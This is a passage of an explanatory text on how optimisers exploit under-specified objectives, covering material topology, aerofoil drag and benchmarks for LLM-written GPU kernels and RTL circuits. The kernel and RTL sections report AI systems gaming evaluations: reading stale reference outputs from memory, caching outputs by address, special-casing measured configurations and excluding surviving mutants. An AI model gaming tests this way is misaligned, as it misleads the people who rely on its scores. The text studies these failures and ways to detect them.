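A part with no checkerboards and no thin hinges can still be a design for the wrong load. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-Guided Clarification*, illustrate the danger with two springs that share one unit of material. The springs get amounts x and 1 − x, their stiffnesses are x³ and (1 − x)³, and the forces on them are θ² and (1 − θ)². Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the specification should have given but didn't. The compliance of each spring is its force squared divided by its stiffness, so the total is

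C = θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³.

The best choice is always x = θ, which gives a total of θ + (1 − θ) = 1. An engineer who optimised for several values of θ and compared the best scores would see 1 every time and might conclude that θ doesn't matter.

Suppose the engineer assumes θ = 0.5 and splits the material evenly, but the true value is 0.2. The compliance is (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/0.5³ = 3.29, which is 229% above the best possible. The even split stays within 5% of the best only for θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. If θ could be either 0.2 or 0.8, the even split is already the best single design for both, so the engineer has to find out which value is correct.

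The sensible comparison is therefore between one fixed design and the best design for each possible specification. Yang and Wang call a complete set of choices for the missing details a reading. For a design d and a reading t, they define the loss as

loss(d, t) = C_t(d)/V_t − 1,

where C_t(d) is the compliance of d under that reading and V_t is the lowest compliance that they found for it. Their method accepts a design only if its loss is at most 5% under every reading that is still possible. If no computed design passes, the method asks a question. It picks the detail for which, even after the least helpful answer, the best computed design has the smallest worst-case loss.

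One three-dimensional example left the height and width of the load open, which gave six possible readings. Across these, even the best design in the initial set had a worst-case loss of 671%. Asking about the height would cut that loss to at most 0.06%, while asking about the width might not reduce it at all. The method requested only the height and accepted a design with the width still unspecified.

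### How often a default went wrong

Yang and Wang tested the method on 36 under-specified problems from research papers, which had 134 possible readings in all. They treated each reading in turn as the intended one and simulated correct answers. In 26 of the 36, the design for the default reading, usually the one the paper appeared to show, failed under at least one other reading.

| Approach | Questions asked | Accepted designs that fail a reading still open | Reference designs computed per case |
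|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the default design | 0 | 101 of 134 | 1.0 |
| Ask about every detail | 188 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Apply the 5% test to the default design only | 117 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Apply the 5% test to all computed designs | 105 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Try a robust design first, then ask | 75 | 0 | 6.8 |

The counts exclude questions that the method always includes, which cover the load's direction and sign and the material budget. Reversing a single load does not change the compliance, so the 5% test would never prompt a question about the sign, though the sign matters a great deal for anything weaker in tension than in compression.

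Most of the saving comes from the test itself, which avoids 71 of the 83 questions that the full method avoids, even when applied only to the default design. The rule for choosing the next question avoided no more questions than a fixed order on these problems, mainly because few of them had more than one detail left to ask about. It helped on a larger set with more open details.

The optimiser produces the robust design in the last row by fitting one design to all the readings at once, minimising a smooth approximation to the largest ratio C_t(d)/V_t. Without any questions, this design was applicable in 98 cases and failed an open reading in 34 of them.

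In a leaner variant that also asked 105 questions, avoiding each question took about 4.6 extra reference designs, or nearly three minutes of computing for a two-dimensional problem and 39 minutes for a three-dimensional one. An engineer who can call the customer should ask everything. The test is more useful when answers are slow, or when whoever wrote the problem can't be reached and the only option is to check whether one design satisfies every reading of it.

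The figure of 26 out of 36 probably overstates how fragile ordinary designs are. Many of the two-dimensional failures happened because the moved load landed on cells the optimiser had left empty, which have a millionth of the stiffness of solid ones. In a separate cantilever test, moving the load from mid-height to 35% of the height multiplied the compliance by about 2,000 relative to the best design for the new position. When Yang and Wang required a solid strip two cells thick along the loaded edge, the same move added only 4.2%. A real bracket has a pad or flange where the load goes in, which the bare formulation lacks. But after they put a solid region around every possible load point and excluded the readings with loads or supports at a single node, 20 of the 36 defaults still failed.

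The 5% test covers only the readings that somebody wrote down, so a design can pass it and still fail badly under a reading just outside the list. The reference V_t is the best design found, which may not be the best possible, so the true loss can be higher than the computed one. With better references, the losses of three accepted designs rose just above the limit, to 5.07% at most. Doubling the mesh resolution changed the decisions in three problems, and in one the worst-case loss of the best design rose from 1.1% to 13.3%. When Yang and Wang replaced their references with guaranteed lower bounds on compliance, the test could accept a design in only 37 of the 134 cases.

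The 5% compliance test also doesn't check stress, buckling or absolute deflection, so the strut that collapsed at 2.5% of its load would be no safer even if it passed. Yang and Wang developed the method on the same 36 problems, so it could save less on new ones.

### Aerofoils with one design point

Wings have an operating envelope even in the simplest case, because an aircraft flies at more than one speed. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, started from an aerofoil that he had designed himself in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. He asked the optimiser for minimum drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. (The lift coefficient is lift scaled by air density, speed and wing area. For a given aircraft in level flight, a higher value means flying more slowly.)

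With no limits on the shape, the aerofoil became too thin to build. After several attempts, Drela settled on constraints that fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the pitching moment (the tendency of the air to twist the wing). With 40 free variables, the drag then fell by 13% according to the text, or by 16% if calculated from the coefficients printed beside that figure.

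The drag reduction applied only at almost exactly the specified lift coefficient. At low speeds, the smooth flow near the surface tends to separate, turn turbulent and reattach further back, leaving a bubble that adds drag. The optimiser had added a bump to the surface that filled this bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the air separated off the bump and formed an even bigger bubble. At higher lift, the drag rose quickly and the wing stalled early. Adding more free variables narrowed the range of lift over which drag improved almost to nothing.

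Drela does not blame the optimiser, which correctly solved the problem as posed. That problem omitted the requirement for low drag at other lift coefficients. He reports no wind-tunnel test of the bumpy aerofoils, so the computed gain at the design point may also have been partly a modelling error.

Drela's second example was the RAE 2822, a well-known aerofoil for speeds near that of sound, which he optimised at Mach 0.74. He first fixed the thickness at a single point, 35% of the way back from the leading edge. Drag fell by 40%, but the wing became thinner on average where the main structural box has to fit. He then replaced the constraint with a limit on the average strain in the box. This time the drag coefficient fell from 0.0178 to 0.0112, or 37%, because the new shape had no shock wave at Mach 0.74. At lower Mach numbers it had considerably more drag than the original, and just above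 0.74 a strong shock formed and the drag climbed steeply.

### Sampling more flight conditions

Optimising a weighted average of the drag at several conditions is the obvious remedy, but it only partly worked for the Daedalus aerofoil. When Drela used two lift coefficients, the aerofoil developed two bumps. It had less drag at both lift coefficients but more between them, and in practice it was still worse than the original. With six lift coefficients it developed six bumps, a result he calls "rather silly". The drag penalty between the chosen lift coefficients was much smaller, and the aerofoil was slightly better than the original over the lower part of its range, but its curves would have been hard to build in a human-powered aircraft.

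Drela got better results with the RAE 2822. Optimising it at two Mach numbers gave no gain above Mach 0.74, so he used four, from 0.68 to 0.76, and gave the most weight to the highest. The result looked like an attractive improvement on the original across the range, apart from a thin trailing edge, a hollow under the nose and a stronger pitching moment. Small bumps remained at the four shock positions.

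Drela suspected that the number of sampled conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of free variables. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, proved a version of this. Take m free variables and r sampled Mach numbers, with r no greater than m. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the drag at the i-th Mach number, a list of how fast that drag changes with each variable, and let wᵢ be its weight. At the optimum of the weighted average,

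w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_r g_r = 0.

Each gradient is then a combination of the others, so they span at most r − 1 dimensions. The space of shapes has m dimensions, which is more than r − 1, so at least one change of shape is perpendicular to all the gradients. A step of size t in that direction changes the drag at the sampled Mach numbers only in proportion to t². At any other Mach number whose gradient is not perpendicular to that direction, the drag changes in proportion to t, and the designer can choose the sign of the step so that the drag falls. If t is 0.01, the fall in drag there is of the order of a hundredth, and any rise at the sampled Mach numbers is of the order of a ten-thousandth.

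If an aerofoil with m design variables is optimised at fewer than m + 1 sampled conditions, its drag between those conditions can still be reduced with almost no increase at the sampled ones. With 20 variables, avoiding this takes at least 21 flow simulations at every step. The proof does not establish how large the reduction would be, or that m + 1 conditions are enough.

Scoring by the worst condition instead of the average helped when Thompson and Layzell took the lowest score from four chips, but it doesn't solve the problem for aerofoils when a short list of Mach numbers stands in for the whole range. Li and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions and with suitable weights, the worst-case and weighted-average problems for such a list have the same solutions. Neither formula accounts for drag between the listed Mach numbers.

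A cheaper remedy came from Huyse and Lewis (2001), in *Aerodynamic shape optimization of two-dimensional airfoils under uncertain conditions*. The real aim, as they saw it, was to minimise the expected drag over the whole range,

∫ C_D(x, M) p(M) dM,

where C_D is the drag coefficient, x the shape, M the Mach number and p(M) how likely the aircraft is to fly at it. As Li and colleagues recount, Huyse and Lewis attributed the bumps to the error in replacing this integral with a sum over a few fixed points. The optimiser exploits that error by carving a trough in the drag curve at each point. Their answer was to move the points at random at every step, so that no trough has a fixed place to form.

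This takes no more simulations per step than a fixed list of the same length. But the score fluctuates from one step to the next, which makes it harder to tell when the search has finished. Huyse (2001), in *Free-form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty*, reports that the statistical approach overcame the localised optimisation that fixed lists had not eliminated. It also automatically gives more weight to common flight conditions, if somebody can supply p(M).

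Li and colleagues kept the sampled Mach numbers fixed and changed how the optimiser chooses each step. Their method searches for the smallest change of shape that cuts drag by the same percentage at every sampled Mach number, and it stops when it can no longer reduce drag meaningfully at all of them at once. They started from the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical aerofoil, with 20 free variables and a range from Mach 0.7 to 0.8. Runs with three, four and eight sampled points produced nearly the same shape. The final values of the variables differed by less than 3% between runs and by about 25% from those of the starting aerofoil.

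Three points are far fewer than the 21 in the proof, but the proof concerns a search that runs to the optimum of a fixed weighted average, whereas this search starts from a reasonable aerofoil and stays as close to it as possible. The flow model in these runs also had no friction, and separation bubbles form only in flow with friction. The runs therefore could not have produced the bumps that spoiled the Daedalus aerofoil, and they do not show that the method would prevent them.

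## GPU programs tuned to the benchmark that scores them

Language models now write programs for graphics processors (GPUs) in feedback loops that score each candidate on a short list of test cases. Some of the winning programs check which test conditions they are running under and switch to code written for them. An aerofoil tuned to six flight conditions can't switch like this, because it has to meet all six with one shape.

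### How a kernel earns its score

A GPU contains thousands of small processing units that work on different pieces of data at the same time. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU and does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to such jobs, so a faster kernel saves money. Most engineers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, but engineers who want more speed can write their own in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.

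KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks, gives a language model a short PyTorch program and asks for a faster replacement. The evaluator feeds both programs the same random inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs agree to within a small tolerance, the score is

speedup = running time of the PyTorch program ÷ running time of the new kernel.

Users want a kernel that gives the right answer for any input, but the original evaluator tried only random inputs of one fixed size per task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how weak this check was. One function in the tasks was relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero. The answer is zero for any x between 0 and 1, so a kernel that only writes zeros would pass on those inputs. The evaluator also ran the PyTorch program first and left its result in memory,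 where the new kernel could read it. It passed another kernel whose parallel threads used one another's results without the necessary safeguard.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and then improved them by evolutionary search, using language models to write the variants. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix at about 57 times the speed. Sakana had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and thrown those results out.

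Outside readers soon tested the kernels. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that another reader found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this within days, said that the system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks", and apologised. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated". Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* relays a Nikkei Asia report in which he put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

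In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues measured an average speedup of 3.13 times for an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks. They then removed 88 tasks as flawed, because the outputs were nearly zero or hardly depended on the input, or because the PyTorch program was needlessly slow. The average speedup on the remaining tasks was 1.49 times.

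One published kernel ran 123.6 times faster than PyTorch. Its task was to run a large three-dimensional convolution, average the result over all channels, apply a softmax and rescale. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The averaging leaves only one number in the list, so the softmax always returns 1, and the kernel writes the resulting constant. Its source code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can leave them out.

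This kernel is correct for every input, although Lange and colleagues call such speedups fake. The flaw is that the task's long calculation always gives the same answer. They also print a kernel for the diagonal matrix, now 51 times faster than PyTorch. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal, so the kernel multiplies each row of the other matrix by one number, whereas the PyTorch program does a full matrix multiplication. Anyone using that PyTorch program would get the speedup by switching to the kernel. But these kernels are poor evidence that the system can write fast code for a well-posed task. The benchmark is supposed to measure that ability, so 1.49 is the fairer figure.

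The paper's new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting conditions, and covers the backward calculations that training needs. Some kernels that the system had tuned for one input size, particularly those for two simple operations, lost speed on sizes it had not tried. A kernel for a more complex block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) expresses the missing requirement as a contract term that the kernel must be correct for every input shape in the declared class, and that the tester must check it on shapes held back from the search.

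### Speeds that the hardware cannot reach

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab also revised its benchmark, KernelBench. *KernelBench v0.1* lists four common patterns of gaming. Some generated programs just call an existing library, and others contain a new CUDA kernel but never run it. Some kernels do nothing and pass because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the reference answer. Other programs run the calculation in one GPU queue while the timer measures another, so the recorded time is too short.

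The lab recommends comparing every result to the fastest time that the hardware allows:

t_min = max(operations ÷ peak computing rate, bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth).

Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision in question, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes only 0.03 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is below 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong. A time close to the limit is also suspicious, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip.

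*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) automates this check by flagging any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than the limit. A language model also reviews the code, since a kernel can skip half its work and still be slower than the limit. Later attempts tended to inherit exploits from earlier ones, so if the first exploit goes undetected, the search can use all its remaining attempts to refine it.

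The limit also has to reflect the least work needed to get the answer. A limit based on a full matrix multiplication would flag the legitimate diagonal-matrix kernel.

The new KernelBench version fixes many tasks whose answers were constant and offers a wider range of random inputs. It also makes many tasks larger. One task that took 0.013 milliseconds now takes about 7 milliseconds. When a task is as short as the original, the time needed to start a kernel can hide any difference in the kernel's quality.

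Timing loopholes still occur. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a team of coding agents to speed up parts of large language models, and some early runs showed speedups of more than 1,000 times. The evaluator timed each kernel repeatedly on the same input arrays, at the same memory addresses. An agent had added a cache that stored the output the first time and returned it whenever the arrays matched. The outputs were correct, so the kernel passed. In real use the inputs keep changing, and a cache that identifies them by address could return an old output for new data.

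Luo and colleagues then told every agent not to use such caches or other shortcuts specific to the test samples. If a cache would be legitimate in real use, the agent had to report the speed with and without it. Their final kernel for the same task was about 93 times faster than PyTorch. It was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer, an established library of optimised kernels, in the official evaluation of a public contest. The contest's evaluator also copies the input arrays, so the instruction may not have been the only safeguard against such caches.

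A speedup above 1,000 times does not prove gaming, though. Another of their kernels, which picks the 2,048 highest-scoring words or word fragments from a text, was 1,101 times faster than PyTorch, but FlashInfer's version was already 52 times faster than PyTorch. If a text has 2,048 fragments or fewer, the kernel selects them all without scoring any, which is a valid shortcut. This shortcut applied to 69 of the 128 test cases, and the speedup on the other 59 ranged from 107 to 756 times.

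### Twenty-two tasks with one hidden configuration each

People noticed the Sakana and caching cases because the reported speeds looked too good, so we can't tell from them how often a winning kernel with an ordinary score fails outside its tests. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured this on 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. The kernels were written in Metal, Apple's GPU language, and ran on an M1 Pro chip.

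Three frontier language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, worked on the tasks separately, each starting from the same working kernel. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the best kernel so far and detailed test results, and wrote a new version. The loop kept the new version only if it scored higher. No prompt encouraged gaming, but the models had information about how the score worked.

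A configuration is a set of parameters, such as the problem size or the modulus for the arithmetic. The search measured each kernel on three configurations and computed

S = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3),

where f is the kernel's speed on a configuration as a fraction of the hardware limit. A wrong output on any of them made S zero. A fourth configuration stayed hidden until the search had finished. The kernel received its parameters only when it ran, and the task description required it to work for general values.

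Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, defined as a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of the 53 (30%), the gain did not carry over to the hidden configuration. Ten of these kernels were slower there than the starting kernel, two gave wrong results, and four came within 2% of the starting speed.

### How the winning kernels failed

Nine of the 16 had fast code for the measured configurations and neglected code for everything else. One cryptographic task multiplies d tables together entry by entry, and d was 2 in every measured configuration. Opus 4.7 added a branch that runs hand-tuned code when d is 2, and described this as "the benchmark case" in the accompanying note. The kernel ran at 8.14 times the starting kernel's speed on the measured configurations, but at 0.90 times that kernel's speed on the hidden one, where d was 3.

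The same failure can occur without any branch, in which case searching the code for suspicious conditions won't reveal it. Opus 4.7 sped up another kernel by rewriting a shared subroutine to use small lookup tables. The measured configurations used the subroutine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times faster. The hidden configuration used it 15 times per thread, which overflowed the GPU's fastest memory and reduced the speed to 0.34 times that of the starting kernel.

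Two winners contained errors in code that the search never ran. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a kernel with code for two number systems, and the measured configurations used only one of them. The kernel was 36.5 times faster on those configurations but failed on the hidden one, because the code for the other number system contained a slightly wrong constant. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its kernel was 46 times faster on the measured configurations and 27 times faster on the hidden one.

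Four other winners passed the hidden test because the task description had revealed it. One description said the modulus would be "3329 or 8380417", and the search measured only 3329. GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each value, and its kernel was 3.92 times faster on the measured configurations and 4.08 times faster on the hidden one. Gallego counts these four as transfers, so they are not among the 16. But they provide little evidence of how the kernels would run with a modulus the description did not list.

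Three winners relied on the statistics of the test data. One task sorts points into buckets and adds up each bucket. The points in the test data were spread evenly, so Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned each bucket to a single worker. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points went into one bucket, and one worker had to process them in turn, so the speedup fell from 6.87 times to 1.02 times.

The last two of the 16 were harmless. Their kernels were better, but the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware limit on the hidden configuration, so there was almost nothing left to gain. In one case the speedup fell from 1.26 times to 1.00 because both kernels ran at 97% of the limit.

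Leaving out the harmless cases reduces the failure rate from 30% to 26%. Adding the four kernels that were given the answer raises it to 34%. The other 33 wins did transfer, sometimes under large changes. One kernel for elliptic-curve arithmetic was 2.70 times faster on the measured curve and 2.71 times faster on a different one, because it read everything about the curve from its inputs.

### A ban that the winning kernel obeyed

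The description of the task with d tables prohibited hard-coding configuration values. The winning kernel complied by reading d from its input at run time, then tested whether d was 2. The code after that test could assume d = 2 as safely as if the value were hard-coded.

The ban failed because it specified how the code should be written, while the engineer cared about how it would run. Many differently written programs behave identically, so banning one leaves the others available, and the search keeps whichever scores best. A second ban, on comparing d to a constant, would probably not have helped much, since a program can get the same effect from a table indexed by d. It would also have excluded good designs, such as one from another task in which Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of three announced sizes and tuned all three equally, and the gain transferred.

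A requirement on the result is harder to evade:

"For every d from 2 to 8 and every listed number system, the kernel shall match the reference output exactly and run at least as fast as the supplied kernel."

All nine kernels with neglected code gave correct answers on the hidden configuration, but eight of them ran slower there than the starting kernel. A hidden test that checked only correctness would have passed all nine, so Gallego recommends measuring speed on the hidden configuration too. Gallego also derives a bound on how much reused tests can inflate a score.

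### Removing the hidden configuration from the description

Three task descriptions had disclosed the hidden configuration by mistake. Gallego reran all three models on these tasks, once with the original description and once with the disclosure removed.

With the original descriptions, which disclosed the hidden configuration, four of the nine winners contained code written specifically for it. This special-casing disappeared in all four cases when the disclosure was removed. In one redacted run, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the hidden case, a 32-byte hash, which is a published standard size. But it tuned the code for every size, and the kernel was about 21 times faster on the hidden configuration. Omitting a test case from the description does not hide it if it comes from a short public list.

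The effect of the disclosure on the final results is less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed the hidden test with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego stresses GPT-5.5's kernel for the two moduli, which fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting speed when the description omitted the second modulus. But the other two models did better on the same task without the disclosure. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus 4.7 from a wrong answer to 2.29. With one run per condition, chance could explain any of these changes. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure causes models to write special code, but much weaker evidence that kernels passed the test because of that code.

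The 30% is also uncertain. All the runs used one chip, and each model tried each task once. Even if the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 runs, and in one the win did not recur. In the repeat of the task with d tables, the kernel was again slower on the hidden configuration, at 0.89 times the starting speed, but it contained no test for d = 2. The hidden configuration also used a different number system, and this time the neglected code was the arithmetic for that system. The original 0.90 may therefore have had more than one cause.

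Sorting the failures into types is also partly a matter of judgement. A language model graded them, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second model that had not seen the grades agreed on 15 of 21 cases, or 18 of 21 when judging only whether the failure was harmless.

### A higher rate from a broader definition

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports a much higher rate of reward hacking, the field's term for gaming a score. Three language models optimised 43 KernelBench tasks for 100 steps each. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. Afterwards the researchers put each kernel into a complete neural network and measured how fast the network trained. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster, or failed. By this definition, 73.8% of the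 optimisations were reward hacking. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the study in full in *SpecBench*.

This count includes many kernels that nobody would call gamed. If an operation takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens training by 1%, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel that. Gallego's 30% comes from running the same kernel with different parameters, and only gains of at least 5% count as wins. The workshop figure instead measures how often a faster kernel made the whole product faster, which a buyer might well want to know. This happened about one time in four.

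More searching made the problem worse. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The early steps may find most of the real improvements, so that later steps find gains that exist only in the test.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the model to review its own search for signs of gaming. Reviews after a random 15% of steps lowered the gaming rate from 78.5% to 61.5%. With reviews after 10% or 20% of steps, the rate was slightly higher than with none, so the improvement at 15% may be luck. A review after every new best score lowered the rate to 59.1% on kernels, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems.

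The rate of reward hacking can also fall without anyone aiming for it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents in which successive versions had rewritten the software around the language model. A numerical grade that did not include kernel tasks decided which versions survived. On 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setting, later versions hacked the reward less often, but the experiment could not show which rewrites were responsible.

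## Digital circuits written by language models and checked by weak tests

Language models also write the code that engineers use to build digital chips. A user can replace a faulty GPU program in minutes, but a fault in a finished chip can require a new set of manufacturing masks. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) puts the cost of such masks at millions of dollars for the most advanced chips. Tests therefore need to catch faults before manufacture, but recent audits have found that many of them accept broken circuits.

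### From code to gates

Register-transfer-level (RTL) code describes a circuit as a set of registers, which store bits, and the logic that computes their next values. The registers all load their new values at each clock tick. Engineers write this code in languages such as Verilog, and a synthesis program turns it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.

Engineers judge the result by the silicon area its gates occupy, the power it consumes, and its delay. Delay is the time a signal takes to pass through the slowest chain of gates, and it limits the clock speed.

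To check whether a circuit works, engineers write a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulation of the circuit and compares the outputs to the expected ones. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that such checking takes up 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. Even so, a test bench can try only a sample of the possible inputs. Testing a 32-bit adder on all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

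### Why leaving out a function pays

Every function of a circuit needs gates, which take up area. If no test exercises a function, the optimiser can remove it, making the circuit smaller without failing any tests.

Suppose the test bench for an 8-bit adder uses only inputs below 64. The largest sum is then 126, so the top bit of the output, worth 128, is always 0. A design that permanently connects this bit to 0 passes every test with fewer gates, but it computes 100 + 100 as 72.

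A correctness gate is the standard defence against broken designs with good scores. A design that fails any test scores zero, and only designs that pass get a score for area, delay and power. The alternative is to make correctness one term in a weighted sum, which lets a design make up for wrong answers by being small. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, trained a language model on each design task separately with the reward

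r = 0.1s + c + 10 · M_ref / M.

Here s is 1 if the code compiles, c is 1 if it passes the tests, and M is the product of area, delay and power, with M_ref the value for an existing reference design. A correct design that matches the reference scores 0.1 + 1 + 10 = 11.1. If every term always counted, a design that compiled but failed the tests would score 0.1 + 0 + 20 = 20.1 if its product were half the reference's. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by stopping the evaluation at the first failure, so a design that fails the tests never receives the third term.

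The gate does not help with the faulty adder, though, because that adder passes all its tests.

### Ten times smaller and twice as slow

A score can also mislead when every design works. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, built a benchmark of 60 RTL design tasks with a strict correctness gate. A design that passes gets the score

100 · min(q, 1.5) / 1.5, where q = (A_ref/A · D_ref/D · P_ref/P)^(1/3)

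and A, D and P are area, delay and power. The reference design has q = 1 and scores 66.7.

A design with a tenth of the reference's area but twice its delay and twice its power has a q of (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 1.357, which gives a score of 90.5. This is well above the reference's score, although the design is worse on two of the three measures. The cap of 1.5 makes no difference because it limits only the combined figure, q.

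This example is a little artificial. A design must also meet the task's clock target, so the delay can double only if the reference has time to spare. Area and power also rise and fall together across the 60 reference designs (with a correlation of about 0.90), so a tiny circuit rarely uses more power. But that correlation means the score nearly counts size twice. For example, a design with half the area, half the power and twice the delay gets q = (2 × 2 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 1.26 and a score of 84.

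Something similar happened in a separate set of repair tasks. The model Claude Opus 4.8 had to reduce the area of a filter by at least 30%. It cut the area by 45% and the power by 63%, but the circuit lost 1.555 nanoseconds of timing margin. The objective did not mention timing, so this counted as a success. A safer specification limits each measure separately:

"The circuit shall pass every test, and neither its delay nor its power shall exceed the reference design's. The smallest circuit that meets these conditions wins."

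### Planting faults to measure the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test bench detects faults. A program makes many copies of a correct design, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the test bench "kills" a mutant when the mutant fails a test. The kill rate is the share of mutants killed.

Bhadra's program makes its mutants by editing the RTL code. It changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", swaps one arithmetic operator for another, inverts an output, reverses the meaning of a reset signal, or makes a register keep its old value. It makes every such change that the code allows, so nobody chooses which faults to plant.

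The counting rules affect the result. Bhadra first checks that the unmodified design passes the tests. For his own tasks, he leaves out mutants that do not compile, because rejecting them is no evidence that the tests work. A mutant whose simulation times out twice counts as missed. Of 1,245 mutants, 96 did not compile, and the test benches killed 1,105 of the other 1,149, or 96.2%.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" has no effect if the two values are never equal. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, and Bhadra does not remove them, so the tests may be better than the kill rate suggests.

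### The audit of RTLLM v2.0

Bhadra then ran the same program on RTLLM v2.0, a widely used set of 50 design tasks by another group, each with a specification, a reference design and a test bench. He could audit the tests for the 46 tasks whose reference design passed its own test bench. In 33 of the 46 (72%), the kill rate was below 95%, the minimum he had set for his own tasks. The other 13 test benches killed every mutant. The median kill rate was 74%.

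Three test benches detected none of their mutants. The 8-bit adder's test bench was run on only one mutant, but that mutant inverted the sum, so the test bench apparently did not check the sum at all. The square-wave generator's test bench missed all six of its mutants, including two with an inverted output. The edge detector's test bench missed all ten of its mutants, but in each one the fault was a register that keeps its old value, so the result does not show that the test bench would miss every other kind of fault.

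The 95% threshold is especially strict for small designs. If a design has fewer than 20 mutants, its test bench must kill all of them to pass, so a single equivalent mutant makes even perfect tests fail. Half of the RTLLM designs had 10 mutants or fewer. But this doesn't explain most of the failures, because the tests for small designs did best. The median kill rate was 100% for the third of the designs with the fewest mutants, 75% for the middle third and 61% for the third with the most. The tests for larger circuits are therefore weak whatever the threshold, although the exact share of 72% depends on it.

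One of the four designs that Bhadra could not audit was a divider whose reference design failed its own test bench. According to the test log, it gave the wrong answer for 123 divided by 123. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the divider's specification and test bench contradict each other.

### Test benches revised to pass

Bhadra originally reported that all 60 of his own test benches reached 95%, but the correct number was 46. AI coding assistants had drafted most of the designs and tests, and he had reviewed them.

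Bhadra had revised ten of the test benches because their kill rates were too low. Their median kill rate before the revision was 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74%. Only three of the ten now pass. Part of the revision was to declare surviving mutants equivalent and drop them from the count. Across 12 tasks, the program had excluded 72 mutants as equivalent. When Bhadra later ran the tests on them, the tests killed 36, which proves that those 36 were not equivalent.

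Putting the excluded mutants back reduced the number of passing test benches from 60 to 49. Three more failed once they lost credit for faults that only a separate formal check had caught, which left 46. Of the 14 that fell below the minimum, Bhadra had revised seven to reach it.

The tests had been gamed, just as designs are. They were scored by kill rate, which was easier to raise by changing which mutants counted than by writing better tests. The program also had a bug. If the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed for lack of tests, and the program reported a perfect score, as if the test bench had killed them all. Running the unmodified design first prevents this error, because that design also fails when the files are missing.

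### Whether models exploit the gaps

If tests miss many planted faults, we know they can accept broken designs, but not how many designs written by language models are broken or whether searching for better scores breaks them.

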